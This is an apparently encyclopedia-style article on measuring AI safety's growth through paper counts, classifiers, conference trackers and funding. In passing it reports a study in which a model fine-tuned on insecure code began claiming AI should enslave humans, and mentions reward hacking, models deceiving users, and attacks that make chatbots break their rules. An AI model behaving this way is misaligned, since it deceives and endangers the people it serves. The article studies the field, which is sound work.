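# Measuring the growth of AI safety as a field: publications, people, courses and funding

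## What counts as AI safety, and how its growth is measured

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. People do this work in universities, AI companies, government agencies and specialised institutes. Some study faults in systems already in use, such as medical software that misses disease more often in some patients than in others. Others study future systems that might escape human control. The field has grown quickly since the mid-2010s, but so has AI as a whole. Safety may have become a normal part of AI, or it may be a small field that grows every year but makes up a shrinking share of AI. Which description fits depends heavily on what one counts.

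### A broad and a narrow sense

In the broad sense, AI safety is any research on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability (whether people can find out why it gave a particular answer) and bias. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a definition like this to count papers. In the narrow sense, AI safety is research aimed at severe risks from very capable AI, such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, is deliberately narrow and openly leaves out many other safety and social issues. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers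 or users intend, counts as AI safety in both senses.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts as AI safety in the broad sense but not the narrow one. It tested an AI model that reads chest X-rays on five datasets from three countries. The model matched or beat radiologists on overall accuracy for several conditions, but it wrongly judged Black and female patients to be healthy more often than others, and the gaps were wider than the radiologists' own. This is a clear case of a harmful side effect, but it has nothing to do with loss of control or catastrophe.

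In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a language model further training on a single task, writing insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The paper belongs in a broad count of AI safety research because the model departs from its intended function. It also belongs in a narrow count because developers who cannot foresee how a small amount of training will change a model's behavior will struggle to control a much more capable one.

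The narrow sense does not fit entirely inside the broad one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and participation. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that need disappears, and with it the pressure on institutions to look after anyone. This could end in extinction, which puts the paper at the centre of the narrow sense. But ETO excludes research on the less direct effects of AI, such as an article on how large-scale deployment might destabilise certain types of government, so it would probably exclude *Gradual Disempowerment* too.

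### The quarrel over the word

Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that people were using "AI safety" for everything from human extinction to the lack of diversity in computer-generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and stopping banks' software from making unfair loans are different problems and need different names. He also suspected that people who scorn the extinction risk were stretching the term on purpose. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, asked only that people name their particular concern. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said by contrast that safety work at universities and technology companies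 had always been broad, and that the British government was narrowing it when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

David Krueger, a founding research director at that British institute, gives a third version in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He says the people worried about extinction broadened the subject themselves around 2015, when they adopted "AI safety" as a respectable label that also covered problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The broader meaning caught on, so some of them later popularised "existential safety" as a name for their original subject.

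In safety science, a safe system is one free of unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe social injustice and human extinction as later additions to this meaning of safety, but take no position on whether the additions are an improvement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) blames AI companies' talk of "alignment" and "capabilities" for moving the meaning of "safety" away from the methods engineers use to assure critical and defence systems.

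*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the best-developed case for the broad sense. It proposes that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. The reasons are partly practical. A field's boundary influences who gets funding and whom governments consult, so limiting the field to catastrophic risks excludes people whose work might reduce a great deal of harm. The paper adds that the methods overlap, since tests for dangerous outputs are useful for work on both catastrophic and other harms. The proposed definition still excludes some work. For example, research on whether those who wield AI hold power legitimately often falls outside the definition because such research is not about reducing harm.

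In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support the same view with a literature review. They searched two databases, added papers by following references from influential work, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates after reading them. Most of these papers dealt with practical faults in existing systems, and the largest group concerned noisy data and outliers. This is evidence that much safety work has little to do with extinction, but it is weaker than it looks. One of their three main search terms was "robust", which almost guarantees papers on noisy data, and they left out the online forums where much of the narrow discussion takes place, as they acknowledge.

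For measurement, Yudkowsky and Aguirre have the stronger argument, whatever one thinks of the politics. A total that combines bias studies with research on loss of control can double without any new papers on loss of control. A broad total is still useful, as long as readers don't take it as a measure of loss-of-control research alone.

### What people count

The most common indicators are outputs, chiefly papers, which are measured using bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of publications, authors and citations. Workshops, dedicated conferences and university courses show whether institutions have taken up the subject, though a simple count treats a course with ten students the same as one with three hundred. People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time staff make one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field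 had about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The last indicator is money, and the main mistake in measuring it is to mix committed money, which a funder has promised or approved, with disbursed money, which it has paid out.

A corpus is the body of publications from which a paper count is drawn. A classifier is a model that labels each paper as AI safety or not, usually from its title and abstract. False positives are papers that the classifier includes but a careful reader would exclude. Misses are safety papers that the classifier excludes.

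In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to judge which of those really concerned safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both. Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, with 83% of co-authorship ties falling within one group or the other.

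In these figures, the choice of definition alone more than doubles AI safety's share of the corpus. The share is 6.3% if all 6,442 papers count as AI safety and 2.8% if only the pure safety papers do. Neither number is a good estimate for AI as a whole, because three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, safety or security, and the safety papers here include robustness work that a strictly narrow count would exclude.

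Because safety papers are rare, even a small classifier error rate can distort their measured share. Suppose 200 papers in a corpus of 10,000 are about safety, and a classifier misses 20% of them and wrongly labels 1% of the rest as safety papers. It finds 160 real safety papers and adds 98 false ones, so the measured share is 2.6% when the true share is 2%. If safety vocabulary then becomes fashionable and the classifier mislabels 3% of the other papers, the measured share rises to 4.5% even though the amount of safety research has not changed.

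All these indicators measure attention and resources, so the size of the field does not by itself show whether the risk is real. Sometimes the same funder supports both the field and the organisations that measure it. Semafor reported in 2024 that the Georgetown centre behind ETO had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

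### Growth and share

Let S be the amount of safety work in a period and A the amount of all AI work in the same period, both in the same unit. Then

share = S / A

If S grows by a factor *s* and A by a factor *a*, the share changes by a factor of *s/a*, so it rises only if safety grows faster than AI. In the invented figures below, safety papers triple in both later cases.

| | Safety papers (S) | All AI papers (A) | Share |
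|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Later year, if AI grows sixfold | 300 | 60,000 | 0.5% |
| Later year, if AI doubles | 300 | 20,000 | 1.5% |

It would be true in both cases to say that safety research had tripled, but its share halved in the first and rose in the second. Even a rising share can be very small, which is why ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* has that title despite reporting fast growth in safety research.

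The choice of A matters as much as the choice of S. For papers, A is the number of AI papers. For staff, it is the number of people who work on AI. For money, it is the amount that companies, governments and donors spend on AI, much of which goes on chips and data centres. Safety's share of papers could easily rise while its share of spending falls.

### Three readings of the growth

The growth of AI safety can be read in three ways. The first is mainstreaming, in which ordinary AI researchers, universities and companies have taken up safety as part of their work. The second is absolute growth with a falling share, in which safety organisations (institutes, programmes and funders set up mainly for this work) keep expanding, but AI as a whole expands faster. The third is relabelling, in which researchers continue their existing work but now call it safety.

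Relabelling is a serious concern. Krueger describes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* how "alignment" began as a name for the problem of building an AI that people could trust not to act against its users, and came to mean little more than getting language models to do what people want, which also describes ordinary product development. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a similar overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They computed a general capability score for each of a few dozen models and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 79%. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at about 68% on average, so MT-Bench behaves much like another capability test, and a company can improve its "alignment" score by training a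 bigger model. Relabelling can also hide safety work. Krueger notes that political hostility to the word "safety" has led to some rebranding as "AI security", and a keyword search may miss that work.

Each reading predicts something different.

| | Mainstreaming | Absolute growth, falling share | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Share rises, even under one fixed definition for all years | Count rises, share falls | Share rises by label or keyword, and hardly moves under a fixed definition |
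| Authors | More come from outside safety organisations, and they take up new topics | Most still come from safety organisations and their training programmes | More come from outside, but their topics are the ones they had before |
| Staff | Universities and companies put a growing fraction of their AI staff on safety | Safety organisations hire, but more slowly than AI companies | Job titles change and few new posts appear |
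| Money | General science funders and companies pay a growing part, and the total outpaces AI spending | Total rises, but AI spending rises faster | Budgets get new names, with little new money |

A falling share is the easiest of these to detect, given a decent figure for A. Mainstreaming and relabelling are much harder to tell apart, since both produce more safety papers from people with no tie to safety organisations and look the same in a simple count of papers. Comparing those people's new papers with their earlier work helps distinguish the two. If a vision researcher has studied noisy images since 2016 and first wrote "AI safety" in an abstract in 2024, that is relabelling. If the same researcher stopped studying noisy images and started studying whether language models deceive their users, that is mainstreaming.

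## AI safety in the research literature as a whole

The broadest count of AI safety papers covers all published AI research, including minor journals and preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). An article in a regional engineering journal counts as much as one from a leading laboratory, so the totals are a poor measure of influence but a fair measure of how far ordinary AI researchers have taken up safety.

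### Early counts

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made one of the first attempts to measure the AI safety literature. They wrote 13 search queries on topics such as fairness, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) and reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the system's designers did not want). They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were on topic, then searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019.

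The number of papers rose sharply from 2015, and explainability and interpretability, two names for much the same subject, contributed more to the growth than any other topic. AI policy had almost no papers until 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can switch a system off) stayed very small. So most of the early growth was in AI safety in the broad sense.

The 90% figure covers only the papers that the queries found, so it doesn't show how many they missed. It may also overstate how accurate the queries were. "Fuzzy systems" appeared as a keyword on 929 of the papers and "genetic algorithms" on 738, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Researchers in those older branches of AI have long described their rules as interpretable, but many of them probably never thought of this as safety work. Juric and colleagues also had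 no count of all AI papers, so they could show that the number of safety papers grew but not what share of AI research they made up.

Two years later the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, tried a method that depended less on vocabulary. CSET's Map of Science sorts publications into clusters by which papers cite one another. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goals from people's behaviour or feedback. Toner and Acharya began with 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% used one of their keywords. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and removed 29 clusters, including some on spelling correction and electronic health records. They then read a sample of abstracts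 from the other 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

The same map had over 1.9 million papers in clusters mainly about AI. The 15,197 papers in the eight safety clusters were 0.8% of that total, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research. Their own estimates of relevance would reduce the 15,197 to about 12,500. But their method misses any safety paper in a cluster about another subject, and they did not look for work on bias. Almost 30% of the 15,197 papers came from a single cluster on adversarial examples.

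AI safety in the narrow sense barely appeared. Toner and Acharya found one further cluster, on superintelligence and the long-term future, with 1,268 papers, and judged about 41% of them relevant to AI safety. Its most-cited item was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular 2005 book that forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within a few decades.

### How ETO counts

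In 2023 ETO launched the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends with a page on AI safety. For that page, ETO uses a trained classifier to apply its broad definition to every AI article in a very large corpus.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote detailed rules for applying the definition. Safety must be a paper's main subject, so a short impact statement in an unrelated paper does not qualify. Eligible topics include robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring, testing under real conditions, and training for people who use AI. ETO leaves out most research on privacy, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, research agendas, and studies of the field itself. Public policy papers rarely qualify, and annotators reject an article if its subject is unclear. *ARCHES* would not count as an AI safety paper under these rules because it is a research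 agenda, and neither would the study by Juric and colleagues, because it is about the field itself.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the count then takes five steps.

1. ETO merges five sources, among them OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, into a corpus of over 280 million articles and removes duplicates. A model trained on arXiv's subject tags picks out the AI articles, provided they date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract.
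2. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as AI safety or not. For 256 of them other researchers made the same judgement independently, and the two verdicts agreed 75% of the time.
3. The team wrote 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules that vote on whether an article is about safety. Of these, 69 look for particular words, text patterns or publication dates, and 14 check which group of similarly worded articles an article falls into. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that their votes were right at least 74% of the time.
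4. The rules voted on the annotated articles and on 15,000 others that staff had not labelled. ETO combined the votes into provisional labels and trained the classifier on those.
5. ETO compared the classifier's verdicts with the staff's own. Of the articles it labelled as safety, 73.1% really were (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test (its recall). ETO then ran it on all the AI articles.

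Trained staff agreed on only three articles in four, so nobody could expect the classifier to do much better. Its test scores do not show how accurate it is on the whole corpus, because ETO drew many of the annotated articles from conferences and workshops where safety work was likely. The published scores imply that about three in ten of the test articles were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the others. At that rate it would have accepted over 150,000 irrelevant articles from the 1.2 million on AI between 2017 and 2022. It accepted only about 30,000 in total, so ordinary AI papers must be much easier to reject than the ones in the test. The proportion of false positives among the 30,000 could be higher or lower than the test suggests.

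Two features of the method could also distort the trend. Some of the labelling functions use the publication year as a clue. If they count a recent date as a sign of safety work, part of the measured growth comes from the classifier itself. The classifier could also understate growth, because ETO built it in 2023 and its change log lists no retraining since. It may miss safety papers from 2024 that use newer vocabulary than the keywords staff chose a year or more earlier.

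Outsiders can check some of this. The full corpus is closed because it includes commercial data. However, the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes the classifier's labels for OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and updates them monthly, according to its *Documentation* for a companion dataset. Anyone who prefers a narrower definition can start from that list and recount.

### Where the 2% comes from

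*The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Researchers published 4.15 times as many in 2022 as in 2017, an increase of 315%, but safety still made up "only 2%" of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the 2% figure to a wider audience and added that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. A year later, ETO updated its count to about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, with growth of 312% and an especially big jump in 2023, and again put safety's share of AI research at about 2%.

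AI safety's share of AI research is 2% in both editions, but each figure is a rounded average over six years, so it can't show whether the share rose or fell within that period. ETO encouraged readers to see the share as steady by explaining that AI research as a whole was growing too.

For the first edition it is possible to look inside the average. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for the same six years, with growth of 121%. Dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5%, so the rounded figure was on the low side to begin with. More importantly, AI output grew by a factor of 2.21 while safety output grew by a factor of 4.15:

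change in share = 4.15 / 2.21 ≈ 1.9

Safety's share of AI articles therefore nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. If both literatures grew at a steady rate, the share rose from roughly 1.7% to 3.2%. Rounding affects these percentages, but the near-doubling holds whatever the totals are.

The AI safety literature can still fairly be called "a drop in the bucket" in size. Over the same period, ETO counted about 400,000 articles on computer vision, 185,000 on robotics and 135,000 on natural language processing. Robotics had six times as many articles as safety and grew by 54%.

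### The 2019–2024 data

In 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) moved its Research Almanac's window forward to 2019–2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* highlighted subjects other than safety, such as language models, which had over 130,000 articles. The Almanac's country tables nevertheless allow a calculation of the world total for safety. They list 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. China's 6,772 articles, at 12%, imply the same. After allowing for rounding in these and the other countries' percentages, the total must lie between about 55,000 and 57,500.

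The total number of AI articles can be estimated the same way. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists 459,932 Chinese articles as 25% of the total and 261,681 American ones as 14%, which puts the total between 1.8 and 1.9 million. As a rough check, ETO also counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million. On these estimates, AI safety made up about 3% of AI articles in 2019–2024.

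| Period | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Share of AI articles | Articles with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% (2.5% from ETO's totals) | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (derived) | – | about 3% (derived) | 21% |

The figures in the table can't support the conclusion that the share rose from 2% to 3% while America's part in the field halved. The older data give 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023 (30% of 45,000), but the newer data have only 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number.

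The most likely cause is a change in the data. In October 2025 ETO updated its sources and the model that matches authors to organisations. An article with no identifiable affiliation counts towards the world total but not towards any country's, so a change in the matching can raise or lower every country's share even if no papers are added. The total number of AI articles may also have changed. The second edition's corpus must have had at least 1.8 million AI articles for its share to round to 2%. That is about as many as the 2019–2024 corpus, although the second edition covered earlier years, when there was less research.

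### Growth by country

Comparisons within the 2019–2024 edition are more reliable because every row uses the same classifier and affiliation data. Nine countries appear in ETO's top ten for both AI safety and AI as a whole. The two columns of shares in the table below are calculated from ETO's figures.

| Country | Safety articles | Safety's share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI | Factor by which safety's share rose |
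|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% | 1.2 |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% | 2.1 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% | 1.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% | 1.7 |
| France | 1,159 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% | 1.9 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2.5% | 176% | 70% | 1.6 |
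| Japan | 931 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% | 2.0 |

AI safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries. Its share of AI research rose most in India, China and Japan, where it is lowest, and least in the United States, where it is highest. For safety papers in the broad sense, this is good evidence that the field is growing as a share of AI as well as in absolute terms. It is weaker evidence that the growth isn't due to relabelling. The classifier uses titles and abstracts and learned largely from keyword rules, so adding a sentence about robustness to the abstract may well be enough for a paper to be counted as safety, even if the line of work is otherwise unchanged.

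India's 1,481% growth was from a small base. Assuming steady growth, India published about 65 articles in 2019 and 1,000 in 2024. On the same assumption, American output rose from about 1,500 to 2,500 articles a year and Chinese output from about 460 to 2,100. China added the most articles, and by 2024 it was not far behind the United States.

The Chinese numbers need particular care because ETO has lost access to many sources based in China and omits articles that appear only in Chinese. Reassuringly, Toner and Acharya found no additional clusters when they translated their keywords into Chinese and searched an older corpus that still included a large Chinese database. ETO also warns that data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete for every country. Missing records would lower the measured growth rates of both AI safety research and AI research, so they should affect the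 comparison between the two less than either rate alone.

Companies that publish a lot of AI research devote a larger share of it to safety than the world average. In ETO's tables, safety accounts for 9% of IBM's AI articles, 8% of Amazon's and 7% of Microsoft's and Meta's, compared with about 5% for Tencent and 3.4% for Alibaba. These figures cover only what the companies chose to publish, and Semafor pointed out that large technology companies have been publishing less since ChatGPT and keeping their breakthroughs private. If a company continues to publish its safety work but withholds commercially valuable research, its safety share will rise even though the research itself hasn't changed.

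### Citations

Researchers cite AI safety articles more often than AI articles in general. In the first edition, safety articles averaged 33 citations and AI articles 16. In the second edition, the averages were 28 and 16. In the 2019–2024 data, the safety average is higher in all nine countries, but the gap varies widely. In Japan the averages are 26.9 for safety and 13.9 for AI, while in India they are 13 and 11.4.

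The lead in citations is more impressive than it first seems, because a fast-growing literature contains many recent papers that have had little time to be cited. But a few famous papers can raise an average considerably, and a broad definition of AI safety includes some of the most widely used techniques in AI. High citation rates show that researchers use work on explainability and robustness, but they don't measure how much attention loss of control receives.

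China publishes more than the United States in AI as a whole but less in AI safety, and the same is true of highly cited articles. Among the most-cited tenth of all AI articles from 2019 to 2024, China has authors on 33% and the United States on 24%. Among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, China has authors on 16% and the United States on 30%. The Emerging Technology Observatory advises against using publication data alone to decide which country is ahead.

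### Searching for the name

A much simpler method is to search for the words "AI safety". *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 publications from Scopus, dated from 1995 to June 2025, that had "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 81.58% had appeared since the start of 2021.

That percentage alone does not show unusually fast growth, because any literature that grows steadily has most of its papers in recent years. A literature that grew about 17% a year, the rate for AI research from 2017 to 2022, would have more than half of its papers in the latest five years. The Scopus literature grew faster, from 10 publications in 2017 to 45 in 2022 and 198 in 2024.

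For 2019–2024, Azmi and colleagues count 445 publications and ETO counts about 56,000, roughly 125 times as many. Part of the difference comes from coverage, since ETO includes preprints and Scopus is selective. Azmi and colleagues also describe their 608 publications as the "most cited", so the full set may be larger. But most of the gap must come from vocabulary. Papers on adversarial examples or biased medical software need not use the words "AI safety", and a search for that phrase will miss those that don't.

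The papers missing from the Scopus study differ systematically from those it includes. The study has 115 publications from Britain and 49 from China, whereas ETO's data has nearly three times as many safety articles from China as from Britain. Chinese researchers evidently do a lot of work that fits the broad definition but seldom call it AI safety. The phrase is more common among people who think of safety as their field, which also affects the list of authors. Roman Yampolskiy wrote 25 of the study's 608 publications, and his university, Louisville, ties with Oxford for the most publications.

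Keyword searches also return irrelevant papers. A search for "safe AI" will return an article on crop yields if its abstract ends with a hope for safe AI in farming. Adding keywords finds more safety papers but also more irrelevant ones. Toner and Acharya had to discard clusters on spelling correction, which probably got onto their list through the keyword "error correction". They left out "distributional shift", the term for a model meeting data unlike its training data, because researchers use it throughout machine learning. Juric and colleagues kept the term but required "generalization" or "safety" alongside it, which hardly narrows the search because generalization is a central concern of machine learning.

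Despite these faults, it is useful to compare a search for the name with a classifier's count, because relabelling existing work should make the name spread faster than the research. Between 2017 and 2022, the Scopus publications grew by a factor of 4.5 and ETO's safety articles by 4.15. Between 2018 and 2023, the factors were 4.5 and 4.1. The Scopus numbers start very low, so the match could be luck, but they show no sign of a rush to adopt the label before 2024. In 2024 the Scopus count rose from 86 to 198, which is faster than the average annual growth of safety research in any of the nine countries. The British government had put the phrase in the name of its new institute the year before, and some of the rise is probably due to wider use of the phrase.

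## AI safety's share of papers at the leading machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. The most prominent general conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). All three peer-review full papers and accept between 20% and 30% of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 alone involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Most of those reviewers do not specialise in safety, so when a safety paper is accepted, it shows that ordinary machine learning researchers thought it good enough for a conference where they compete for places themselves.

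Roytburg and Miller chose these conferences for their corpus because they are central to AI research. They left out preprints, partly because preprints are not peer reviewed and partly because authors often post a paper online while a conference is considering it, so the same paper could be counted twice. The corpus therefore misses much safety work that appears only in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Conference acceptances are a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the safety field.

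### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in 2026, covers the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, 55,794 in all. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on the most capable models and on misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
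- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Most of the robustness, explainability and bias research that ETO counts as safety would fall into the second and third classes here. The tracker's safety class is therefore closer to the narrow sense, but still wider, because it includes studies of how language models work internally and attacks that make chatbots break their rules, whether or not the researchers were thinking about catastrophe. The tracker's makers would have liked to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models are poor at this and that people sometimes disagree.

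They published their prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can dispute a label, but their summary of the results gives no error rate. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety papers.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | +0.4 |
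| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.0 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | +0.3 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | +0.6 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | +2.6 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | +1.9 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | +2.3 |

### Separating the growth into its parts

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the number of all accepted papers rose 4.4-fold, so safety's share rose 25-fold. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Nearly all the growth in safety papers therefore came from the rising share rather than the growth of the conferences.

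| Period | Growth factor, safety papers | Growth factor, all papers | Growth factor, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 11.2 | 2.45 | 4.58 |
| 2023–2024 | 3.66 | 1.35 | 2.72 |
| 2024–2026 | 2.70 | 1.35 | 2.01 |
| 2019–2026 | 111 | 4.44 | 25.0 |

The 25-fold figure is fragile because the model labelled only nine papers from 2019 as safety. If it had labelled five more, the increase would have been 16-fold. Measured from 2020, the share rose 12-fold.

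The missing NeurIPS papers distort the counts more than the share. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) lists 7,033 papers for ICLR and ICML in 2025, so the 11,979 at the same two conferences in 2026 are a 70% increase. Including NeurIPS would make both the 111 and the 4.4 considerably larger. The share should change much less, since the tracker's makers found similar shares at all three conferences. If anything, NeurIPS will raise it slightly, because its papers are the latest of the year and the share has been rising.

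### A second count

Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to study how AI research deals with anti-Black racism. Safety made up 0.5% of them in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The tracker's figures for the same years are 0.7%, 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1%.

The close match would be stronger evidence of accuracy if the two projects were more independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva's papers, the four classes are nearly the same as the tracker's, and both projects used DeepSeek models. Any mistake those models share would appear in both series.

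However, Silva checked the labels by having a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat the work on samples of the papers. Its labels matched the original model's 95% of the time on which of the four classes a paper belonged to, and 98% of the time on whether the paper was about safety or ethics. One of the study's authors then judged the cases where the labels differed. The original model was wrong in 18 of the 30 differences over the initial screening, each time by keeping a paper it should have dropped.

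Silva expected the screening to let in too many papers, so in a second step a model reread the candidates and removed any in which safety was only a side note. This cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. The second step is the least reliable part of the method. The two models agreed on it 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

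The second step greatly affects the factor by which safety's share appears to have grown. According to Silva, the final series runs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened one every year, so the upward trend does not depend on the screening. But a gap of that size lowers a small share proportionally much more than a large one. On the screened labels, safety's share rose from roughly 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2025, a factor of four. On the final labels, it rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, a factor of 13. The tracker shows a factor of 8.6 for the same years. All three series show a rise of five or six percentage points, which is a much safer figure to quote than any of the multiples.

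The tracker's website also has an experimental trend line for arXiv, but its makers list a proper analysis of preprints as future work, so it can't yet serve as a check. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a rougher search beyond conferences. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude pick out those that were clearly about safety. The database has close to 4,000 papers, against 2,319 in the tracker from 2020 onwards. It doesn't include a total for all AI papers, so it gives no figure for safety's share, and it is biased towards work that resembles the starting papers.

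### What caused the jump between 2023 and 2024

If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 136 safety papers in 2024. They accepted 370, far more than chance would explain.

The most obvious cause is that more researchers began studying large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ICLR takes submissions in autumn, ICML in winter and NeurIPS in spring, so most researchers had little time to respond before the 2023 deadlines, and 2024 was the first year in which the full effect could appear at all three conferences. The topics of safety papers also fit this explanation. In Silva's data, the groups of topics concerned mainly with attacking, testing and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers (about six) in 2020 to 60% (about 770) in 2025, which accounts for three-fifths of all the growth in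 safety papers.

Some of this growth comes from the definition. Under Silva's rules, research on adversarial examples counts as reliability if the model is a narrow vision system and as safety if it is a language model. A researcher who fooled image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the safety count without changing their methods or motives. Sometimes counting the later work as safety is fair, since getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is a new problem, but often it is close to relabelling. The tracker may have the same bias. Although it counted some research on such attacks in its early years, its makers describe the line between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy.

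The rule about attacks probably exaggerates the growth, but safety's share would have risen a great deal without it. Interpretability, the study of how models represent information and reason, provides a partial check. Silva counts it as safety even when the model is a toy, so a switch to language models affects its count less. Interpretability and a few papers on monitoring grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to 417 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Their share rose nearly eightfold, compared with about twentyfold for the rest of safety.

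A direct test would split the share in two:

safety's share ≈ (fraction of papers about language models) × (fraction of those that concern safety)

If language models' share of all papers grew but safety's share of language-model papers did not, safety gained ground because its subject became popular. If both shares grew, researchers who study language models also turned more of their attention to safety. Neither the tracker's four classes nor Silva's classes distinguish papers on language models from other papers, so nobody can yet calculate these shares from the published classes alone.

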